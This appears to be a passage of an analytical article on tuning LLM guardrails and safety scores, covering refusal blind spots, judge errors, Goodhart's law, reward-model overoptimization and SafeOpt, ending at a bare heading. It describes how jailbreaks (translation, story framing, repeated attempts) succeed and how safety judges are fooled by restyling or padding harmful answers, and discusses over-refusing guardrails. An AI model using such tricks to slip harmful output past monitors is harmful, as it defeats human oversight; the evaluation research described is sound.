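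If the same thing happened in Abdulkadir's study, the mild filter stopped nearly every jailbreak, and the rate of 0.90 mostly counts jailbreaks it stopped. The baseline of 0.98 would be equally hard to interpret, because a classifier that reacts to the prompt can't show whether Mistral complied. The main consequence for the search is that a term with 40% of the weight is almost constant across the mild configurations, so it can't help rank them.

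One remedy is to record refusals separately. *WildGuard*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, describes a judge that reports, for each exchange, whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. Abdulkadir's classifier instead gives one probability for the request and response together.

### The missing cost of refusing harmless requests

A guardrail over-refuses when it turns away harmless requests. Abdulkadir describes the benign harmful-response rate as a proxy for over-refusal, but it measures how often responses to harmless requests look harmful. Refusals usually don't look harmful, so it misses most of them. The following estimates of how this affects the score are again inferences.

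Adding the mild filter to the bare model lowered the harmful-response rate on benign requests from 0.42 to 0.22. The study's metric counted this as a 20-point improvement, but the filter can lower the rate only by replacing answers with refusals. Unless random variation in the answers explains part of the drop, at least 10 of the 50 benign requests must have received a canned refusal. If the scoring threshold was 0.5, all 21 that the classifier had flagged received one. Across these two cases, the filter's benign pass rate would have fallen from 100% to between 58% and 80%.

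A system that refuses every request without running the language model would be useless, but it would get the best possible score if the scorer treats refusals as safe. Both attack success rates and the benign harmful-response rate would be zero, and the response time would be close to zero. If the scorer instead reacts to the prompts, the three rates would probably be similar to those of the mild filter. The system would still score better on response time, because Mistral needed about seven to nine seconds for each answer. The study didn't select such a system because none of its 48 configurations could refuse everything, but a search that could move the filter threshold freely might select one.

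Counting refusals makes this much harder. *MAS-Guard* (2026) describes an automated search over guardrail prompts that maximises balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the benign pass rate. A guardrail that refuses everything catches 100% and passes 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as a coin toss. The search also had to keep false alarms at or below 1%, which rules out such a guardrail completely. (A hard limit can apply to missed attacks instead.)

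### Three faults of safety scores

The study illustrates three faults that can occur in any safety score. The score can omit a quantity that matters for safety, the scorer can miss the same problems the system misses, and the weights can let a reduction in one harm offset an increase in another.

Safety metrics commonly omit refusals and repeated attempts. Abdulkadir tested each prompt with a single exchange, which he lists as a limitation. Suppose guardrail A always fails on 10% of attack prompts and never on the rest, while guardrail B fails 5% of the time on every prompt. With one attempt per prompt, the attack success rates are 10% for A and 5% for B, so a search that tests single responses would choose B. With 50 independent attempts per prompt, the rates are 10% for A and $1-0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$ for B.

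The effect also occurs with real models. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent Llama 2, an older open model, 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak added. When the model answered each request once, none of the answers counted as harmful. When it answered each request 100 times, their strictest judge found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand gave about 42%.

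When the same classifier filters answers and scores them, the filter and the metric share a blind spot. Abdulkadir acknowledges that neither will catch behaviour the classifier consistently mislabels, and recommends separate models or human evaluation. The search can make the problem worse by shifting harm towards behaviour the classifier misses. Suppose that with one system prompt, 40% of answers to attacks are harmful and the classifier misses a tenth of them, while with another prompt 30% are harmful and the classifier misses half. Switching to the second prompt reduces the share of harmful answers but raises the share that are harmful and undetected from 4% to 15%.

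| System prompt | Truly harmful | Measured with filter off | Harmful answers that pass the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 36% | 4% |
| Second | 30% | 15% | 15% |

These figures exclude false alarms. A search that tunes the prompt with the filter off will choose the second prompt by a wide margin. Once the team turns on the filter, almost four times as much harm gets through as with the first prompt. If the team leaves the filter on during the search and scores at the same threshold, both prompts may appear to have an attack success rate of zero, and the choice between them will depend on the other terms of the score.

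**Weights** set an exchange rate between harms. In Abdulkadir's score, one percentage point of malware success is worth four points of the benign rate. Two configurations from his grid, both with the mild filter, show what this means:

| Written instructions | Malware | Jailbreak | Benign | Score without response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both jailbreak instructions | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.542 |
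| The same plus one malware instruction | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.544 |

The second configuration has two more malware successes out of 50 than the first and seven fewer flagged responses to harmless requests. Their scores are nearly equal, so a 0.4-second difference in average response time can determine which one the search keeps.

Whether an exchange rate is sensible depends on how common attacks are. Let a share $\pi$ of requests be attacks, let a missed attack do harm $h$ and let a refused harmless request do harm $r$. The expected harm per request is

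$$\pi h \times \text{missed-attack rate} + (1-\pi)\, r \times \text{false-alarm rate}$$

A score with weights $w_m$ and $w_f$ on the two rates ranks configurations correctly if

$$\frac{h}{r} = \frac{w_m}{w_f}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

If one request in 1,000 is an attack, weights of 4 to 1 make a missed attack as bad as about 4,000 refused harmless requests. With the Gemini filter's weights of 5 to 50, the figure is about 100. Neither is obviously wrong, but a team that copies a weighted score from a paper also adopts its trade-off between these harms. Abdulkadir says he picked his weights by hand and a real deployment would probably treat the rates as separate objectives or constraints.

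### How judge errors change the score

Even a score that counts everything depends on the judge. Let $\alpha$ be the true attack success rate, $t$ the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags and $f$ the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected measured rate as

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured rate}] = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

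If $t$ and $f$ are the same for every configuration, a drop in the true rate lowers the measured rate by $(t-f)$ times as much. A judge with $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.2$ shrinks every difference between configurations to 60% of its true size but, apart from noise, doesn't change their ranking. A judge can therefore be quite inaccurate and still be useful for tuning.

The ranking can be wrong when the judge's error rates differ between configurations. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 0.5, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. For these figures to hold, the judge must flag 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless outputs from one system, and 90% and 30% from the other. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy for each system wouldn't reveal this difference.

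A search can therefore lower the measured rate without reducing harm by finding a configuration that lowers $t$. A change in writing style may be enough. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 model responses that people had labelled, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories. A human annotator who saw only the rewritten versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. Four safety judges were less consistent:

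| Judge | Harmful responses missed, original style | Harmful responses missed, as stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |

The HarmBench judge also raised fewer false alarms on stories, 14% instead of 22%. If half the responses were harmful, its measured attack success rate would be 0.55 in the original style and 0.39 for the stories. A search that could add "answer in the form of a story" to the system prompt would lower the measured rate by 16 points with no change in harm. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the test had only 50 harmful responses.

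Eiras and colleagues also added harmless text around the responses as an attack on the judge. WildGuard, the most accurate judge in the original test, then labelled every harmful response as safe. A search over response formats could produce a similar effect by accident if, for example, one option were a long disclaimer.

### How often judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic figures. The researchers ran five attack methods against four open models, using 100 harmful requests, and collected human labels for 6,642 responses. They then tested four widely used judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Accuracy was often close to 50%. The HarmBench judge scored 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unmodified requests and 58% on Gemma-27B's. Changing the threshold didn't help much. For one judge, the chance of ranking a harmful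 response above a harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

However, the study's sample makes the judges look worse than they would on ordinary output. To save on labelling, the researchers had people label only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. StrongREJECT had therefore misclassified every harmless response in the sample, and obvious refusals were largely absent. The coin-flip result applies to this difficult subset and doesn't cover harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed.

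The sample is more useful for showing how many reported successes are real. The paper counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses among those flagged, so only 22% were harmful (the text swaps the two percentages). The researchers corrected attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. One attack generates many responses and keeps the one most likely to count as harmful, so each extra response gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless one. On the smallest model, this attack had the highest reported success rate and the lowest corrected one.

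These errors are a reason to use different judges for filtering and scoring, but the second judge may share the first one's mistakes. Three of the four judges were right only 17% to 30% of the time on responses that the other three had all misjudged. If the judges' errors were independent, their accuracy on these responses would have matched their overall accuracy. A majority vote isn't reliable either, because in some cases the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

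Judges are also better at detecting some kinds of harm than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that they are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. A search that scores both with one judge will have a clearer signal about violence than about unsafe advice. Rewriting the judge's instructions may not help. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges new context or a different definition of safety. The judges were unlikely to change their verdicts where the new information differed from what they had learned in training.

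Another approach is to tune the judge against real outcomes before using it to tune anything else. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, did this for a judge that decides whether an AI agent has completed a task. They evolved the judge's written criteria on examples with known results. On a customer-service test, the tuned judge passed 11.5% of failed attempts, compared with 17.3% for a generic judge. The whole difference comes from three attempts. The same three account for the change in overall agreement with the true outcomes, which wasn't significant, so the fall in false passes isn't established either.

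### Can attack success rates from different studies be compared?

Teams often choose a guardrail, or a starting point for a search, from published attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two such rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and both measure it accurately. Many published comparisons fail the first condition. In one, a method that tries different sampling settings appeared to beat an older attack by 89% to 31%. The newer method had 392 chances per request and counted as successful if any of them worked, while the older attack had one chance. If each response has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent chances are enough to succeed on 98% of requests.

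Test prompts labeled harmful can include some that a model should answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts that an earlier study had designed to violate providers' usage policies. Of the ten prompts on political activities, one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if the model complied, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A guardrail tuned to block all ten would have a lower attack success rate, but it would also refuse legitimate questions.

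Nguyen and colleagues measured how much an attack's success rate depends on the evaluation procedure. They ran eight attacks against three open models, with 50 requests each, and scored the responses in three ways. One attack translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when measured by matching refusal keywords, 62.7% by a trained classifier and 2.7% by a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two procedures and last under the third. The team inspected 50 responses from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

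The number of attempts had a similar effect. Against the same model, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, and one that wraps it in a science-fiction story succeeded 32% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues then cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, and its rate fell to 16%, while the story attack rose to 66% when given five attempts instead of one. They did not repeat the full experiment and do not claim statistical significance, but differences this large are hard to attribute to chance alone. They make it unsafe to compare rates from papers with different judges or numbers of attempts.

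A single search normally uses the same prompts, judge and number of attempts for every configuration, so most of these problems disappear. The remaining problem is that the judge may err more on some configurations than on others.

### Can a crude metric still beat tuning by hand?

One reply is that tuning by hand is no better. Abdulkadir points out that teams usually tune guardrails informally, and that the results are brittle and hard to reproduce. An engineer who reads 20 answers and adjusts a prompt also relies on a small, unrepresentative test. And if the judge's errors are similar across configurations, a search that uses it will tend to move toward better configurations.

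*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a guardrail with two thresholds for checking prompts and one for reviewing answers. The original settings were 0.30, 0.90 and 0.50. A grid search over all three raised macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives the safe and unsafe classes equal weight, from 0.9351 to 0.9512. With the new settings, the system also answered fewer harmful prompts and refused no more harmless ones. But the researchers selected and evaluated the thresholds on the same data, so part of the gain may be luck.

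Abdulkadir's experiment doesn't test the claim. He compares Optuna with grid search on the same score, which shows that Optuna finds a low score faster. He doesn't include a hand-tuned configuration or measure safety independently of the classifier.

A proper comparison would give engineers and the search the same amount of time and the same tuning prompts. It would then test the resulting configurations on new attacks and new harmless requests, with responses labeled by people who don't know which configuration produced them. It should also hold the benign pass rate fixed, because any guardrail can stop more attacks by refusing more. The Jev study compares two versions of its guardrail this way on XSTest, a public test set. One version refused 4.0% of safe prompts and answered 18.5% of unsafe ones. The other, with its threshold adjusted to refuse the same share of safe prompts, answered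 14.5% of unsafe ones.

The test doesn't have to be huge. If two configurations get different results on 20% of attacks, about 630 attacks give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five percentage points at the 5% significance level. The test would need several engineers and several runs of the search, because using one of each would mostly measure that engineer's skill.

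## When does harder search make safety worse?

How long a team should run the search depends partly on the kind of error in its score. With bell-curve noise, as in the earlier calculations, a longer search keeps improving true safety on average. Other kinds of error can make true safety level off or even fall while the score keeps rising.

Write the score as

$$M = S + \xi$$

where $S$ is true safety and $\xi$ is the error, which now includes everything the score gets wrong and not just chance. The outcome depends on how likely very large errors are (the "tail" of $\xi$) and on whether large errors tend to occur in unsafe configurations.

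### How the tail decides

Suppose two configurations have true safety 0 and 1, and their errors come from the same distribution. A configuration with true safety $S$ and error $\xi$ scores above $m$ with probability $P(\xi > m - S)$. The table shows how many times more likely the safer configuration is to score above $m$.

| Error distribution | $m=3$ | $m=6$ | $m=12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 17 | 290 | 108,000 |
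| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, $P(\xi > x) = 1/x^3$ | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

When errors follow a bell curve, large ones are so rare that raising the cut-off increasingly favours the safer configuration. With exponential errors, its advantage is constant, so after a certain point harder selection brings no further gain. A power law has a heavy tail, so the chance of a large error shrinks more slowly than under any exponential. An error of 12 is then hardly rarer than an error of 11, so a very high score is almost no evidence of safety, and the expected safety of the selected configuration falls back towards the pool average.

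No entry in the table is below 1. This holds for any error that is independent of safety, because the safer configuration needs a smaller error to reach the same score. With independent errors, a longer search can therefore lose gains that a shorter one had made, but on average its winner is at least as safe as a configuration picked at random. (As with noise alone, it may still be less safe than the configuration in use.)

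El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved versions of these results in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They keep only the top fraction $\alpha$ of options by score and study how the goal changes as $\alpha$ shrinks. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are independent and exponential, the average goal rises to a plateau. With power-law errors, it rises, then falls sharply and ends at the average over all options. If the goal also follows a power law, the result depends on which tail is heavier. The score becomes more reliable at the top if the goal has the heavier tail, but if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, score and goal are negatively correlated among top scorers.

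A high correlation between score and goal doesn't show whether harder search will make safety worse, because that also depends on how the errors are distributed. For a bounded goal with power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that keeping a smaller fraction of the options than about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive, where $\rho$ is the correlation across all options. With a correlation of 0.9, that threshold is the top 49%. Picking the best of 48 configurations would require a correlation of about 0.9998. If the errors follow a bell curve instead, a correlation of 0.9 means that each extra point of score brings 0.81 points of safety, however hard the team selects.

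Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved results for much broader families of distributions in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, again assuming that error and goal are independent. If the goal has a finite mean and the error has a heavy, well-behaved tail that is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the expected goal returns to its original average as the cut-off rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal instead grows without limit.

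### When large errors go with unsafe configurations

The selected configuration can be less safe than a random pick only if the scoring error depends on safety. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an extreme example in which the error has the same variance and averages zero at every level of the goal, but has a thicker tail where the goal is worse. As the cut-off rises, the expected value of the goal falls towards minus infinity. A team would not detect this problem by checking the average and typical size of its scoring errors, even if it checked safe and unsafe configurations separately.

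Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied two cases without independence. In one, goal and error jointly follow a bell curve, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. For a high cut-off $m$,

$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

The formula gives a falling goal only when $a+c$ is negative. If the goal's variance exceeds the error's, the goal keeps rising, whatever the covariance between them. Since $a+c$ is the covariance between score and goal, a team could detect a negative value by carefully measuring the true safety of a few dozen random configurations.

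In their other case, the goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error has a power-law tail and tends to be large when the goal is small. The expected goal falls towards zero, its lowest possible value. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, which is the opposite of the pattern for independent errors. With a minimum error of 1 and a cut-off of 10, the formula gives an average goal of about 0.01 for a tail exponent of 3 and 0.0001 for an exponent of 5.

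The two papers use "weak" and "strong" differently. In this table, "correlation" means the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers.

| Regime | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Correlation stays positive | Correlation stays positive and the goal reaches its maximum |
| Benign | Not a separate category | Correlation fades to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
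| Weak | Correlation is near zero | The average goal stays short of its maximum |
| Strong | Correlation is negative | The average goal falls to its minimum |
| Infinite | The average goal falls without limit | Counts as strong |

A bounded goal with independent power-law errors is therefore strong in the 2024 terminology and weak in the 2025 one.

Light tails don't guarantee a good result either. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal follows a standard normal distribution. The score equals the goal except for middling options, those with a goal value between −1 and 1, where it includes a normally distributed error with variance 4. The error averages zero at every level of the goal. The average goal is 0.74 among options that score above 1, but only 0.32 among those that score above 4, because most of the very high scores belong to middling options with large positive errors.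 Kwa and colleagues give the limit for extreme cut-offs as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, since the best middling options need the smallest errors to reach a given score, but either way the gain is capped. The same could happen in guardrail tuning if the judge were accurate on very good and very bad configurations but erratic on those in between.

### A scoring fault in one configuration out of 1,000

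Suppose one configuration in 1,000 triggers a scoring fault. For instance, a filter setting may produce output that crashes the judge, and the scoring code counts each crash as "no harm found". Suppose also that true safety in the pool has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the score equals true safety except when the fault adds 10. A random search of $n$ trials then has a probability of $1 - 0.999^n$ of including at least one configuration that triggers the fault.

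| Trials | Chance of meeting a fault | Winner's average score | Winner's average safety | The same, if faulty configurations are 3 points less safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.7 | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 11.0 | 1.1 | −1.9 |

The third and fourth columns assume that the fault is unrelated to safety. The best of 5,000 sound configurations would score only 3.7 on average, so a faulty one almost always wins if the search tries it. On average, the winner of a 100-trial search is safer than the winner of a 5,000-trial search, although its score is much lower.

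When the search tries exactly one faulty configuration, the winner is typically no safer than a randomly chosen one. When it tries several, it keeps the highest-scoring one, which is why the average safety at 5,000 trials is still 1.1. The advantage of having several disappears if they all reach the best possible score, such as an attack success rate of zero, because the search can't rank them.

In the last column, the fault is correlated with unsafe behaviour, as it would be if the answers that crash the judge were mostly the long, detailed, harmful ones. After 5,000 trials, the average winner would be less safe than about 97% of the pool. An engineer might notice a score 10 standard deviations above average, but a fault that added only 5 standard deviations would produce the winner almost as often and be easier to mistake for a real improvement.

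### How much pressure does a search apply?

The number of trials is a crude measure of search pressure, because going from 10 to 100 changes the winner much more than going from 1,000 to 1,090. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection moves the distribution of outcomes from where it started. Rank all configurations in the pool from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest). A random pick has a uniform rank $u$, while the best of $n$ independent picks has density $nu^{n-1}$. If there are no ties, the divergence between the two is

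$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For $n = 1{,}000$, this gives $6.91 - 1.00 \approx 5.9$ nats. The best of 48 gives 2.9 nats, and the best of 2,500 gives 6.8. Doubling a long search adds only about 0.7 nats.

The formula applies to random search. An adaptive search uses earlier scores to choose where to look next, so it can reach configurations that random search would almost never try. Suppose a guardrail has 20 on/off settings, one combination triggers a scoring fault, and each setting that matches that combination raises the score slightly. A random trial has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the combination. A search that changes one setting at a time and keeps every improvement reaches it within 21 trials, if the scores aren't noisy. If the score rises only at the exact combination, the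 adaptive search loses this advantage because earlier scores don't show which settings match.

An optimiser can learn little from pure noise, which may explain why Bayesian optimisers did little worse than random search in the overtuning study by Schneider and colleagues. But when a score has a systematic fault, it can improve gradually towards that fault, and an optimiser can follow the improvement. Results from searches where noise is the main source of error are therefore weak evidence that a better optimiser is harmless when the score has a systematic fault.

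Divergence from the starting model is not a fair way to compare different search methods, because some changes to a model increase it without affecting any score. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which updates a model step by step towards higher scores, moved much further from the starting model than best-of-$n$ selection did for the same amount of optimisation. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, which are probably also a better basis for comparing parameter searches.

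### When omitted qualities compete for the same resources

Leaving part of safety out of the score can create the harmful kind of dependence even if the scoring has no errors. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several qualities that people value, all of which draw on limited resources. The optimiser's score measures only some of them. If the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted quality ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could raise the score by shifting some resources from it to a measured quality, so the state wouldn't be final.

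Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Limited attention and screen space keep the sum of the four squares at or below 100. The score counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and none can fall below zero. The score is 2 and the true value is 16. An optimiser might first reach 5, 5, 5 and 5, which raises the score to 10 and the true value to 20, the highest possible. It then continues to 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0, which raises the score to 14.1 but lowers the true value to 14.1, less than at the start.

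Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give two conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete score eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level. First, an omitted quality must be able to fall far enough. Second, in people's preferences, extreme gains in one quality must not make up for extreme losses in another. (Formally, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set.)

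In safety tuning, the shared resource might be reviewers' time. If a company divides a fixed number of review hours among four kinds of alert but scores only two of them, a thorough search will leave no hours for the other two. The damage is limited because hours can't fall below zero, but reviewers could still miss every serious incident in the two unscored categories. The argument depends on the alerts competing for hours. A change that fixes a software bug may improve both scored and unscored alerts, and a search that finds mostly such changes will do more good than harm.

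### Measuring the decline in reward models

In an influential 2022 experiment, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised answers against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score.

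The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-$n$ selection, the researchers fitted the gold score $R$ with

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. They chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. Larger proxies trained on more data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences.

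The formula implies that the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence at the peak. In best-of-$n$ selection, if the peak comes at $n = 10$, the whole gain is gone by about $n = 740$, and if it comes at $n = 100$, the gain lasts until about $n = 5$ million. By this formula, extending a random search to 200 trials carries little risk if it is still improving at 100.

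Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the gold score to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned to score longer answers higher may keep doing so after extra length stops helping. Independent bell-curve noise can't explain the decline, because under such noise the gold score would rise steadily with the proxy score.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether heavy tails could be responsible by examining the scores of two open reward models. They used 30,000 random token sequences for each model and, for one of them, also 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. If the errors were also light-tailed and independent of quality, stronger optimisation should have kept helping. They therefore suspect that the errors depend on quality, and that the features that produce large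 errors may also make answers worse. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

The experiment's main limitation is that the gold score, which stood in for the truth, came from a model with the same kind of architecture as the proxies. The experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want, so actual usefulness could start to decline earlier than the gold score does.

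*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a theoretical task in which a small error in the objective causes severe misalignment. An agent earns a large reward for reaching the final goal, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives a reward one twentieth as large for an intermediate step, the agent maximises the proxy by staying at that step forever. The size of the difference between a proxy and the goal is therefore a poor guide to how much harm optimising the proxy will do.

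Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions a highly capable agent that maximises almost any fixed, outcome-based objective will produce a catastrophe. They define a catastrophe as performance below a threshold that lies between the value of acting with no information and the value of competently pursuing an unrelated objective. Preventing one by specifying the objective better would require an impractically large amount of information about the designers' preferences. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is harmless, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results. This pattern agrees with the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, but the proof doesn't test whether their curves hold for newer reward models.

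### Do these results apply to a few hundred configurations?

Training can adjust billions of numbers over thousands of steps, so it can gradually build behaviour that exploits a score, whereas a tuner that picks from a list can only choose what is already on it. Most of the theorems also assume that the cut-off rises without limit, but a random search of 200 trials selects roughly the top half percent, and errors much rarer than that usually don't affect it. The scoring fault above would turn up in about 18% of such searches.

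Whether the score is bounded also matters. Kwa and colleagues' main theorem covers training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward by very rarely giving answers whose rewards are enormously too high. Its behaviour hardly changes, so the penalty is close to zero, and its answers are on average no better than before. An attack success rate prevents this, because each test answer counts as 0 or 1. One strange answer out of 50 changes the rate by only two percentage points, so a fault must affect many answers before it can determine the search's result.

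The claim that random behaviour is harmless applies less well to safety configurations. In Marklund and colleagues' example, a coding agent at an electricity company would need considerable skill just to get a change accepted. A random safety configuration, however, can be dangerous immediately, for instance if it sets a filter's threshold so high that the filter never blocks anything.

There is also evidence that even a one-parameter search, without any training, can select a very bad setting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender with a single adjustable number, which controls how far each recommendation moves in response to the user's feedback. Their score underestimated how strongly past recommendations change what the user asks for. Across 100,000 random settings, the score and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the best score was 0.19, and its true value was 986.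 The best true value was 56,539, at a setting of 0.31. The simulation is highly simplified, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge, and 100,000 trials is far more than most safety teams would run.

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance where optimisation becomes harmful, because that would require knowing how the error is distributed, and therefore the true goal. They consider the strong regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI, but note that the mathematical results cover only specific families of distributions. Calling it the default seems too strong for a filter or a braking margin. A team can have people check the settings chosen by a short search and a long one on new cases. This may show that the search has passed the turning point, though it won't predict where that point is.

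Whether a small search meets an exploitable fault depends on how many of the available configurations trigger one. If one in 20 does, a search of 48 random configurations has a 91% chance of including at least one. The risk also grows when a team tunes repeatedly against the same score. Fifty random trials a week make 2,600 in a year, which gives a 93% chance of meeting a fault that only one in 1,000 configurations triggers. If each search keeps the previous winner unless something scores higher, a faulty configuration will stay in use until someone measures it in another way.

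## Do "safe" optimisation algorithms keep a machine safe while tuning it?

In the guardrail searches described so far, a bad configuration did no damage because it was tested only on prompts written for the purpose. Tuning a machine is riskier because engineers often have to run each configuration on the machine itself. A drone's controller, for example, turns the drone's position error into a tilt command, using numbers called gains that set how strongly it reacts. The drone lags behind its target if the gains are too low, and oscillates and may crash if they are too high. A simulation can supply rough gains, but engineers usually finish the tuning on the real drone because some parts, such as a manufacturer's built-in electronics, are hard to model.

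Ordinary Bayesian optimisation is poorly suited to keeping a machine safe during tuning. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) points out that it tends to test unstable controllers early on, because it often learns most from configurations far from those it has already tried. Berkenkamp and colleagues were the first to tune a controller with SafeOpt, an algorithm Sui and colleagues had published earlier that year. SafeOpt tries only configurations that its model rates as safe with high probability. This protects the machine if the model is right about how quickly safety changes between configurations, and if the quantity it keeps within limits captures what could go wrong.

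### How SafeOpt chooses the next trial

Engineers give the algorithm a score $M(c)$, one or more constraints $g_i(c)$, and at least one configuration that they already know is safe. A constraint might be the smallest distance to an obstacle during a trial, minus the required distance, so that a negative value means a violation. The task is

$$\max_c M(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(c) \geq 0 \text{ for every } i$$

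and every configuration tried along the way must satisfy the constraints too.

The algorithm models each of these unknown functions as a Gaussian process, which gives a best estimate $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every untested configuration. The model assumes that similar configurations give similar results. An engineer chooses the kernel, a formula that sets how fast the correlation between two results falls as their configurations get further apart.

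Suppose that before any trial the model expects $g$ to be 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the first trial measures $g = 1.5$ with almost no noise. For a configuration whose result has correlation $k$ with the tested one,

$$\mu = 1.5\,k, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{1-k^2}$$

SafeOpt calculates a lower bound $\mu - \beta\sigma$ and allows a configuration only if this bound is at least zero. With $\beta = 2$, the results are:

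| Correlation with the tested configuration | Estimate | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.43 | 0.31 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 | Only just |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.70 | No |

The third configuration is probably safe, but the algorithm won't try it until results from closer configurations have raised its lower bound.

Each round then has three steps:

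1. SafeOpt finds the set of configurations whose lower bounds satisfy every constraint.
2. Within that set, it looks for configurations that might have the best score and for "expanders", whose results might show that further configurations are safe.
3. It runs whichever of these it is most uncertain about, measures the score and the constraints, and updates the model.

The early trials mostly extend the safe set, and later ones refine the best configuration. At the end, the algorithm returns the allowed configuration with the highest lower bound on its score.

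The original SafeOpt had a single constraint, a minimum score. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended it to several separate constraints. They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial satisfies every constraint and, after a finite number of trials, the returned configuration is close to the best one that the algorithm could safely reach. SafeOpt may never reach a better region that lies beyond a band of unsafe configurations.

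### What happened on the quadrotor

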